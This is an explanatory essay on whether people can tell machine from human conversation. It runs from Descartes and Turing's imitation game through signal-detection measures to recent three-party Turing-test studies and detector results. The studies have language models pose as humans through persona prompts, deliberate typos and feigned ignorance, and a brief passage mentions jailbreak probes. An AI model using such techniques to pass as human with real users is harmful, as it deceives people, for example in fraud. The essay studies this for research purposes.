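# Telling machine intelligence from human intelligence, and what the difficulty means for trust in automated systems

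## What does it mean to tell machine intelligence from human intelligence?

People have proposed ways of recognising a machine by its behaviour since at least the seventeenth century. The best known is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with hidden partners and must say which of them is human. For decades it was mostly a thought experiment, and the few machines that attempted it did poorly. That changed with large language models, systems that learn to continue text from very large amounts of it and are usually trained further to converse and follow instructions. These systems now write essays and hold conversations, so teachers marking coursework and people chatting with strangers online have a practical reason to care about the difference.

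"Telling machine intelligence from human intelligence" can mean at least three things. It can mean determining whether a person or a machine produced something (origin), whether a machine does a task as well as people do (performance), or whether a machine works internally the way a person does (process).

Suppose an exam asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a correct proof is handed in. The marker can judge performance by checking the steps, but cannot tell the proof's origin from the text, because a good student and a language model can both supply this proof in nearly the same words. If an invigilator watched a student write every line by hand, with no device in the room, that would settle origin but not process, since the student may have worked the argument out or memorised it without following it. The invigilator's observation alone would not settle performance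 either, because people write wrong proofs too. Even knowing that the writer had reasoned step by step would leave the marker to check the proof for slips. Nor would it show that the writer was human, unless only humans can reason that way, which is the point in dispute.

The answers do provide evidence about one another. Instant, faultless arithmetic is good performance, and it also strongly suggests a machine. But that inference depends on an assumption about what people and machines are usually like, and such assumptions go out of date.

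### Descartes's two tests

In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines built to look and move like people, and gave two tests for telling them from real people. One was flexible speech. He allowed that a machine might utter words in response to particular prods, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But he argued that it could not arrange words in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

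Descartes's other test was general action. He accepted that machines might do many things as well as any of us, or better, but he thought they would fail at others. Those failures would reveal, in the English translation that *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reproduces, that the machines acted "solely from the disposition of their organs" and without knowledge. He was therefore willing to infer how machines worked from the tasks they failed. He expected these failures because he thought human reason can be used on every occasion, whereas a mechanism needs a particular arrangement for each particular action, and no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements for the whole of life.

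That claim is about engineering as well as minds, and the engineering has counted against it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) pointed out that a single digital computer, given enough storage and speed and a suitable programme, can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody has to build a new mechanism for each new action. He therefore treated the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour as a complaint about storage capacity. This means that one cannot rely on a narrow repertoire to identify a machine, although a wide repertoire does not show that a machine acts from knowledge.

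Descartes may have influenced Turing directly. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, argues from Turing's personal papers that Turing knew of Descartes' speech test and probably had it in mind in 1950. On Abramson's reading, both men wanted to use behaviour as evidence of its internal causes, although they disagreed about what the right causes are. Philosophers have attacked that kind of inference ever since.

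### Turing's game, his criterion and his prediction

Turing's imitation game starts with three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex. C knows them only as X and Y, and must question them to decide which is the man and which is the woman. Their answers are typed so that C can't identify them by voice. A tries to mislead C, and may describe a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. B tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because A can insist on the same thing.

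A machine then takes A's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator, C, would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. His criterion compares these two error rates. If interrogators mix up the man and the woman in 30 games out of 100, a machine does well when they also decide wrongly in about 30 out of 100 games with the machine.

A later passage of the same paper has a man play B, and the wording leaves it somewhat unclear what C must then decide. A few readers have held that C should still judge gender. Abramson reports that nearly all commentators take the task to be telling human from computer, and counts the machine as successful if the judge does no better than chance. Modern experimenters mostly follow that reading.

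A machine that is better at arithmetic can do worse in Turing's game. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing later explained that a machine programmed for the game would not try to answer arithmetic questions correctly, and would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. So Turing meant success in the game to count in favour of thought, but a machine that fails might still think.

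Turing's criterion is separate from his forecast about the pace of progress, which appears some pages later, though readers often confuse the two. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Turing did not offer the five minutes and the 70 per cent as the pass mark, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they are adjustable settings of the test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that he said in 1952 that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass the test without restrictions.

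A machine that deceives interrogators in 35 games out of 100 fulfils Turing's forecast, since they are right only 65 per cent of the time, but it clearly fails the standard that they do no better than chance. Confusion between the two standards contributed to claims in 2014 that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition. The trial was too small to show even that the chatbot met the forecast, which is about an average interrogator.

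### One witness or two

Researchers call each hidden partner a witness, and they run the game in two forms. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions one witness and decides whether it is human or machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes such a test with 500 paid participants in five groups. One group served as the human witnesses. Members of the other four each had one five-minute conversation with a human, a language model (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5), or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. This form is easy to run, and it avoids a complication of Turing's design, where the result depends partly on how human the other player happens to seem.

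In a three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine side by side and must say which is the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used a split screen to show both conversations. The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator takes the machine for the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent. The interrogator's accuracy is 100 per cent minus the win rate, so Turing's forecast of 70 per cent accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 30 per cent.

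Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person, whereas in the two-party test they have only a mental picture of how people talk. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, so they cannot be misled by assuming that nearly everyone is human. Jones and Bergen add that a machine with a 50 per cent win rate is indistinguishable from a human, whereas one that does well in a two-party test might merely be easy to mistake for one. But a 50 per cent win rate shows only that these interrogators could not distinguish the machine from these human witnesses in the time they had. A bored or curt human makes the machine's task easier. Even so, the three-party test is worth the added complication for a claim of indistinguishability, because it gives a definite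 chance level to measure against.

A win rate far above 50 per cent, unlike one at 50, means that interrogators can separate the two kinds of witness but are labelling them the wrong way round. A machine can be easy to tell apart because it seems more human than the humans. If interrogators chose it as the human in 90 games out of 100, they could be right 90 per cent of the time by reversing every verdict.

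### Passing is a failure to find a difference

A machine fails when interrogators pick out the human more often than guessing would explain. A pass at 50 per cent means only that the experimenter did not detect such a difference. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that claiming a pass is awkward because it requires them to confirm a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect.

A test can easily miss a real difference between a machine and a human. If interrogators click at random, any machine will pass, and in a small experiment a machine will often pass even if they are attentive. Suppose interrogators can identify the human 60 per cent of the time, and an experimenter runs 20 games. By the usual statistical threshold, at least 15 of the 20 verdicts must be right to rule out guessing. Interrogators with this skill would reach 15 in only about one experiment in eight, so the other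 seven would find no significant difference.

A test therefore needs to include a weak machine. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check that their interrogators could detect an obvious difference. Its win rate was 23 per cent, well below chance among both the students and the paid online participants. The interrogators were therefore not all guessing, which makes it informative when a stronger machine does not score well below chance. The check is coarse, because it shows that people can notice a crude program but not how small a difference they could detect. Testing a series of machines, each a little better than the last, would help estimate that.

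### Sensitivity, bias and base rate

Counting correct verdicts has another weakness, which is clearest in the two-party form. In 1952 Turing described a version in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he saw a risk that jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Such a jury would identify every machine without showing any ability to tell machines from humans.

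Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell two sources apart from the judge's leaning towards one answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to verdicts on human and machine text. The ability is called sensitivity, written d'. When the judge labels witnesses one at a time, d' = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of machines labelled "machine", F is the share of humans labelled "machine", and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d' of zero means the judge does no better than chance. The leaning is called response bias, and its usual measure is the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative when the judge leans towards "machine".

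Here are three imaginary judges. Each gives 100 verdicts, on 50 machines and 50 humans.

| Judge | Says "machine" of a machine (out of 50) | Says "machine" of a human (out of 50) | Right verdicts (out of 100) | d' | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 48 | 26 | 72 | 1.70 | −0.90 |
| Cynical | 40 | 40 | 50 | 0 | −0.84 |

The careful judge and the suspicious judge separate humans from machines about equally well. The suspicious judge says "machine" more readily, and so catches eight more machines but also wrongly labels sixteen more humans as machines (false positives). The cynical judge catches 80 per cent of the machines, the same share as the careful judge, but cannot tell machines from humans at all. Reports of the share of machines caught should therefore also give the share of humans wrongly labelled as machines.

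In a three-party test, a general suspicion of machines cannot bias the verdicts, because each verdict names one human and one machine. Judges may still favour one position, such as the left of the screen or the first of two texts, and Zhao and colleagues measure that bias separately. Being able to compare the two witnesses also helps the judge. On the standard model, an unbiased judge with a d' of 1.68 is right 80 per cent of the time with single witnesses, but about 88 per cent of the time with a human and a machine side by side. This difference quantifies the claim that the three-party test is harder for a machine.

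The table also assumes that half of the witnesses are machines. The share of cases that are machine-made before anyone applies a test is called the base rate. If only 10 of the 100 witnesses are machines, the same careful judge catches 8 of them and wrongly accuses 18 of the 90 humans. Sensitivity has not changed, and 80 of the 100 verdicts are still right, although a judge who labelled every witness human would get 90 right. But only 8 of the 26 witnesses labelled "machine" are machines, so a "machine" verdict is now right about 31 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent in the table.

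## Can people tell a machine from a human in conversation?

ELIZA, the weak machine in Jones and Bergen's experiment, is a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychotherapist in typed conversation. It only followed hand-written rules, but people credited it with humanlike qualities, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. In 1972 physicians struggled to tell whether transcripts came from a human or from PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. In 1991 Hugh Loebner founded an annual competition for such programs. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) recounts its history. At first the judges questioned one partner at a time, and only on a topic that the partner had chosen. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal each year, and from 1994 the contest also offered a silver medal to any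 program that convinced half the jury. The organisers adopted the three-party form in 2004 and held the last contest in 2019.

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot of the 2014 claims, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its odd replies. In a far larger experiment in 2023, more than 1.5 million people played an online game called "Human or Not", in which they chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bots were language models with invented backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and some left mid-game. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. They must therefore have been right in more than 68 per cent of their games with humans, which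 implies a d' above 0.7, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

### Three-party games with modern models

In a 2024 two-party test with 500 participants, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of conversations and real people to be human in 67 per cent. Taken at face value, these rates give a d' of about 0.34, a small ability to tell the two apart. The 54 per cent alone would hide this ability because it looks like chance. The form of the test therefore matters, since in a three-party test interrogators compare a person and a machine directly.

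Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the online platform Prolific. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The software delayed the machines' replies according to message length, so that interrogators couldn't identify them by their speed. After at most five minutes, the interrogator judged which witness was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. A typical conversation had eight messages, so interrogators usually got only about four replies from each witness.

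The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The other set added a persona prompt, which told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two main models after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the win rates from the 1,023 five-minute games and from a later experiment with fifteen-minute games.

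| Machine | Students, 5 min (%) | Online, 5 min (%) | Both groups, 5 min (%) | Online, 15 min (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

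With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half of its games in both groups. Interrogators picked the actual human only 27 per cent of the time. Random guessing can't produce that result, though it can usually explain a pass.

The 56 per cent for LLaMa is less reliable because it averages two rather different results. Online participants judged LLaMa to be the human more often than not, while students did so in 45 per cent of their 108 games, with a plausible range of roughly 36 to 55 per cent. The students may have been guessing, or they may have had a modest ability to spot LLaMa that the experiment was too small to confirm.

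According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can seem more human than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines talk. They judge a machine to be human when it talks the way they expect people to and not the way they expect machines to, and real people don't always talk as expected. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

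The students did somewhat better than the online participants against every machine, but GPT-4.5 still beat them. Their advantage may have come from being able to ask about things a fellow student would know, such as lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often did not consistently help.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and 396 games that all lasted the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It scored 59 per cent, which is only marginally above chance after correcting for the number of statistical tests. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, but it is unclear whether this was because of the extra time or the change of model.

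LLaMa allows a fairer comparison of short and long games. Among online participants, its win rate fell from 65 per cent in the short games to 56 per cent in the long ones. The drop could easily be chance, but interrogators in the five-minute experiment also did better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer, so extra time may help a little. Even with fifteen minutes, interrogators did no better than chance against either language model, although the same people told the human from ELIZA 83 per cent of the time.

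### Which questions help

Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They set knowledge or reasoning problems, the sort of question Turing had in mind, in only 12 per cent.

The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as one telling it to ignore them. A person will probably be puzzled by this, whereas a model may obey or carry on too smoothly. But few interrogators tried these strategies, and Jones and Bergen point out that the strategies may not have caused the higher accuracy, since people who are good at the game for other reasons may also be more likely to think of them. An experiment that assigned strategies to interrogators at random would show whether the strategies themselves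 help.

Questions about human experiences were among the least useful for telling people from machines, even though such experiences seem central to the difference. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, and the models learned from that writing. Asking about the weather was no more useful. A model can't see the weather, but an interrogator who doesn't know where the witness is can't check the answer.

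The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts show a similar mismatch between the cues people notice and the cues that help them judge correctly. They most often cited the witness's style, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase, and the flow of the conversation. Some reported only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators based them on how directly a witness dealt with questions (one complained of a witness who always asked a question back) or on something the witness didn't know.

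### Why a machine gains by seeming ignorant or careless

Mistakes help a machine pass as human because interrogators expect machines to make fewer of them than people do. Suppose an interrogator thinks that people misspell something in 30% of messages and machines in 3%. One misspelling then multiplies the interrogator's odds that the witness is human by ten. But if the machine has instructions to misspell as often as people do, a misspelling is no evidence either way, and the interrogator's much greater confidence is unjustified.

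A witness who can name the capital of every country or multiply large numbers mentally looks like a machine, because most people can't. Turing had already seen this when he wrote a wrong sum into his sample dialogue. Benjamin Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models passed as human by making the kinds of mistakes people make, rather than by displaying knowledge.

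Some interrogators thought even ELIZA was the human and the real person was the machine, because they found ELIZA sarcastic or rude and expected an AI system to be more polite. They had learned what modern chatbots are like, and ELIZA behaved very differently. This isn't quite the ELIZA effect as people usually describe it, which involves attributing a mind to a simple program.

Even a cue that is easy to fake in principle is useful until machines fake it well. In Jones and Bergen's games, not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. This suggests that the models were worse at hiding what they knew than at writing casually.

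### A test on Turing's own instructions

Temtsin and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Interrogators at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand questioned a human and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo side by side in 37 games and identified the machine in 36 of them.

To follow Turing's instructions closely, the experimenters also ran 37 games between a man and a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16, or 43 per cent. They were wrong 57 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent with GPT-4-Turbo, so the machine failed Turing's criterion by a wide margin. Temtsin and colleagues add that 43 per cent doesn't differ significantly from 50, so later experimenters could skip the man–woman game and compare machines with chance. That supports Jones and Bergen's use of chance as the benchmark, even though the two teams reach different conclusions about machines.

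There was no time limit. The games with the machine took 14 minutes on average, and the man–woman games 24. Only 4 of the 74 games ended within five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues argue that the usual five-minute limit stops interrogators from asking as much as they would like. But the extra time may not explain their interrogators' success, because GPT-5 and LLaMa still passed as human in fifteen-minute games in San Diego, slightly longer than the average game with the machine in Canterbury. The length of a game in Canterbury also did not predict whether the interrogator got it right, though this is weaker evidence because there was only one error in the machine games.

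The choice of machine and prompt seems a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5. It was instructed to play a student at the university, but also to use formal language in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation, which is a strange way for a student to chat. In San Diego, GPT-4o without a persona did about as badly as ELIZA, and Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which interrogators detected older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

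The two findings are compatible. Temtsin and colleagues show that a capable model can fail badly, and they are right that one shouldn't generalise from a pass by a single well-chosen combination of model and prompt. But their own experiment tested only one model with one prompt, so it can't support their general conclusion that recent claims for language models are unsupported. A different model with different instructions did much better in San Diego.

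### A test in Finnish, with a prompt the model wrote

Both of those experiments were in English, the language with the most training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, chose Finnish because they expected a model to struggle with it. Models have much less Finnish text to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance.

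The researchers also changed who wrote the prompt, describing the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asking it for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. The suggested persona was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly and informally, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question, and isn't trying to seem clever or helpful. The researchers used that prompt and added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

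Thirty-six people completed the game, each as the judge in one conversation and the human respondent in another. The judge posed a question, saw the two answers together, and said which was human, how sure they were and why. Judges did this at least three times before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and sessions lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The prediction failed, and the model passed by the researchers' criterion.

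With so few judges, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent, leaving out the three who were undecided. The test also did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to check whether these judges could detect an obvious difference. The result therefore does not show that Finnish speakers in general cannot recognise the model.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the overall score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 question-by-question verdicts by the kind of cue the judge relied on. Judges who went by language, such as slang, grammar or typos, were wrong more often than right. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, or probed for known limitations of language models, although the evidence for probing was weaker.

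Colloquial Finnish was the least reliable cue. The judge cited it as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one exchange, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One respondent, writing in relaxed spoken Finnish, told the child not to worry about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge identified the first respondent as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, but the human had written the second answer.

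In earlier games of this kind, people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, and language was the most reliable cue because outsiders used slang clumsily. The Finnish judges relied on the same cue, but the machine was better at slang than they assumed. If they had known this, they could have ignored the cue, or even treated good slang as a sign of a machine. Some of the model's success therefore depended on the judges' beliefs about machines, which may change.

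### Judging in a group

Di Maio and colleagues dropped the separate role of interrogator. In their "Turing Hotel", 17 people and 19 chatbots, which ran on four small language models that anyone can download, met in online chat rooms of four. Nobody knew how many of the others were human. After three minutes of free conversation, everyone, including the chatbots, had to say which of the others were people.

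The human participants were 72 per cent accurate and the machines 47 per cent, but a judge who labelled everybody a machine might also have scored 72 per cent. This depends on how accuracy was measured. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, which would give a guesser a one in eight chance. But their chart presents accuracy as the share of individual participants labelled correctly, and their other figures fit that reading. People picked out 66 per cent of the humans, and half of those they labelled human were machines. If all these figures describe the same set of labels, about 28 per cent of the participants being judged were human and the other 72 per cent were machines.

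The judges still had some skill. On the same reckoning, they labelled 66 per cent of the humans as human but only about 25 per cent of the machines, which gives a d' of about 1.1. By contrast, the machines tended to label everyone human.

People could use visible differences to spot the machines here. Humans wrote about five words per message, while the machines wrote more than three times as many. Humans also made about twice as many spelling mistakes and sent far fewer messages. A good persona prompt can remove these differences. The models here had personas too, but they were much smaller than those in the San Diego and Finnish tests. The Turing Hotel therefore shows that people can still recognise weak imitators in a lively group chat, but it provides little evidence of how they would do against strong ones.

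### Imitating someone the judge knows

In all of these tests, the machine could invent any persona. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a machine the harder task of imitating one of the paper's authors in front of his friends.

The first games involved only people. In ten groups of three acquaintances, one person had to work out which of two hidden partners was a named friend and which was the other friend impersonating them. The players discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions unrelated to it. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Even people who know each other well apparently find it hard to recognise a friend from ten minutes of typing when they can't ask about shared memories.

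For the machine version, the imitated author supplied about 434,000 messages from ten years of conversations, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software searched the messages for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and gave them to the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the test, notes and autobiography. Twenty friends who had known the author for two to thirteen years then played without knowing a machine was involved.

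In ten rounds the model competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the interrogator picked the model in seven. In another twenty rounds the model competed with the author himself, and the interrogator picked the author in thirteen. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but accuracy in the rounds against the author could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent, so the interrogators may well have been able to recognise him more often than not. Wellyanto and colleagues treat the results as only suggestive.

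The model's errors were mostly exaggerations. It kept repeating the author's favourite greeting and used too many emojis, and it never pushed back when a friend insulted it, though he would have. It had access to many facts about his life but seldom used them. When the real author mentioned a bachelor party in New Orleans that he and an interrogator had attended, the model received the message but didn't follow up on it. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

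Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an experiment in which acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how likely each was to come from a particular person. Current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did much better with strangers. So how well a machine imitates a person depends heavily on what the judge already knows about that person, and judges in an ordinary Turing test know nothing about either witness.

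### Have machines passed?

Some machines have passed Turing's test as it is usually interpreted. In San Diego, ordinary people questioned a human and a machine side by side for five minutes. They did no better than chance at telling two language models from humans, though they could identify ELIZA as a machine. Critics question the length of the sessions, the skill of the judges and the help the models got from their prompt.

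The fifteen-minute games have somewhat weakened the objection that the tests are too short. No one yet knows what would happen over several hours, when a model would have many more chances to contradict itself or show that it knows too much. Jones and Bergen propose such tests, partly because a fraudster may keep up a conversation for much longer than fifteen minutes.

The choice of judges leaves a more serious gap. The interrogators in San Diego had no training and no feedback on their verdicts, and Jones and Bergen leave rewards, practice and the recruitment of experts in AI or psychology to future work. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had said that interrogators should not be experts on machines. That is a fair way to run Turing's test, but a pass then doesn't rule out that someone with more expertise could identify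 the machine. There is some reason to think that insiders would do better. Segersven and Henttonen mention a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Software might also detect differences in the transcripts that no human judge noticed.

GPT-4.5's win rate was 73 per cent when its prompt gave it a persona and 36 per cent without one, so one could argue that the researchers passed the test and the model merely followed their instructions. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good reply to the question of whether a machine can pass for human, but a weaker one to whether the machine understands what makes people seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that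 the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires.

In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona, which was much like the one the researchers in San Diego came up with: young, casual, brief and a little unreliable. The experiment was small, and matching the length of the answers removed one possible clue to which were the machine's. But it is no longer safe to assume that a human has to tell a model how to seem human.

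A much stricter test has been designed but not yet run. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview a computer and three humans, spending two hours with each candidate. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans.

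None of the experiments described here met those terms. The longest conversations in San Diego lasted an eighth of the required time. Some Finnish sessions came closer, at up to 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions and was also answering someone else's. The bet is demanding because of its long interviews rather than its scoring. A computer with an independent 30 per cent chance of convincing each judge would still convince at least two of the three about one time in five. A single pass under these rules would therefore be weaker statistical evidence than the hundreds of short games in San Diego, but we would learn much more from it about how a machine handles sustained questioning.

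## When people cannot tell, is there no difference or do they miss it?

An interrogator may do no better than chance for two reasons. The machine may write so much like a person that nothing in the text points to its origin, or the text may contain clues that the interrogator overlooks or misreads. Zhao and colleagues use "encoding" for the information a text contains about its origin and "readout" for how much of that information a judge extracts. A better judge could beat chance if the problem is readout, but not if the text encodes nothing about its origin.

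Suppose a machine puts a comma before every "and", while people do so about half the time. An interrogator who judges only by friendliness will score 50 per cent, as if the machine were a perfect imitation, but one who counts those commas will identify the machine within a few messages.

If one judge can reliably tell machine text from human text, that proves the two differ. Failures prove much less, because the next judge may look at something the others ignored. Researchers have therefore tried other judges, such as statistical software and language models, on the same kinds of text.

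### Paired answers to short stories

Zhao and colleagues took their texts from the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read about a social situation, such as a lie or an ironic remark, and explain what a character means or thinks. They kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't spot the machine by its mistakes. Each of 3,824 people read one story with two answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Some had to pick the machine's answer and others the human's. The GPT model that wrote the machine answers also judged the same pairs.

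To estimate the encoding, the researchers scored the answers on twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights the features to predict which answer came from which source.

| Source of the machine answers | Judge | d', picking the machine | d', picking the human | Accuracy of the feature model (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
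| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 92.5 |

These d' values come directly from choices between paired answers, so an unbiased judge with a d' of 1.36 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and one with a d' of 0.27 about 55 per cent.

GPT-5's answers were more like people's than GPT-4's were, since the feature model was worse at telling them from human answers. But the feature model still got more than nine pairs in ten right, while people who had to pick the human answer did barely better than chance. Most of the differences between GPT-5's answers and people's were still there, but people weren't using them.

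Part of the reason seems to be that judges were looking for signs of GPT-4. Its answers were longer than people's, so judges in the first series reasonably took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many judges still relied on length. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answers and gave more weight to punctuation and typos, which suggests that familiarity helps people update the cues they use. But familiarity made no clear difference when they had to pick the human answer, and frequent chatbot users in San Diego had no consistent advantage either.

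GPT-4's score of −1.11 shows that readout can also fail when a judge uses the right feature but gets its meaning backwards. GPT-4 relied on length about as heavily as people did, but it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to pick the machine or the human. This helped on the first task and hurt on the second. Reversing its verdicts on the second task would have made it as good as the human judges.

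GPT-5 made neither mistake. It treated dense punctuation and redundancy as signs of a machine and typos as signs of a person, and its d' was about 2 in both tasks, close to the maximum. Even a flawless judge would have scored only about 2.6, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, from eight verdicts at a time and with a standard correction for perfect scores.

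GPT-5 was much worse at explaining its choices. Its explanations named many of the features that predicted its verdicts, but often got the direction of their effect wrong. For example, they listed an analytical tone and greater detail as signs of a machine, although both made GPT-5 more likely to judge an answer human. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, its explanations scored about 0.30 for direction. People who had judged GPT-4's answers scored above 0.6, and those who had judged GPT-5's also did better than GPT-5. Someone who asked GPT-5 how to recognise machine writing could therefore get worse rules than the ones it follows.

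The comparison between people and the feature model is somewhat unfair to people. The model learned its weights from answers with known sources, whereas each person made one judgement and got no feedback. Also, no one told the GPT models to imitate a person, so although the 92.5 per cent figure is good evidence that GPT-5's ordinary writing differs from people's, it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain with a persona prompt.

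### Rereading the San Diego conversations

The San Diego conversations allow a test of that, because some of their machines had a persona prompt and beat the interrogators outright. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. In each pair, the same interrogator talked to a human witness and to a machine. New judges read both conversations and had to say which witness was human. They read the same words as the original interrogators but couldn't ask questions.

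| Judge | All pairs (%) | Machine without persona (%) | Machine with persona (%) | ELIZA (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTZero | 89.4 | – | – | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9 | 95.8 | 59.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 57.6 | 100 |
| People | 54.6 | 68.5 | 39.9 | – |

Hager and colleagues report that GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in wording, did about as well on the persona conversations as on the others. People had picked the real human in only 40 per cent of the persona games, so the conversations contained clues that the interrogators missed or read backwards. At least for these machines and this persona, passing the Turing test depended on interrogators failing to recognise differences that were there.

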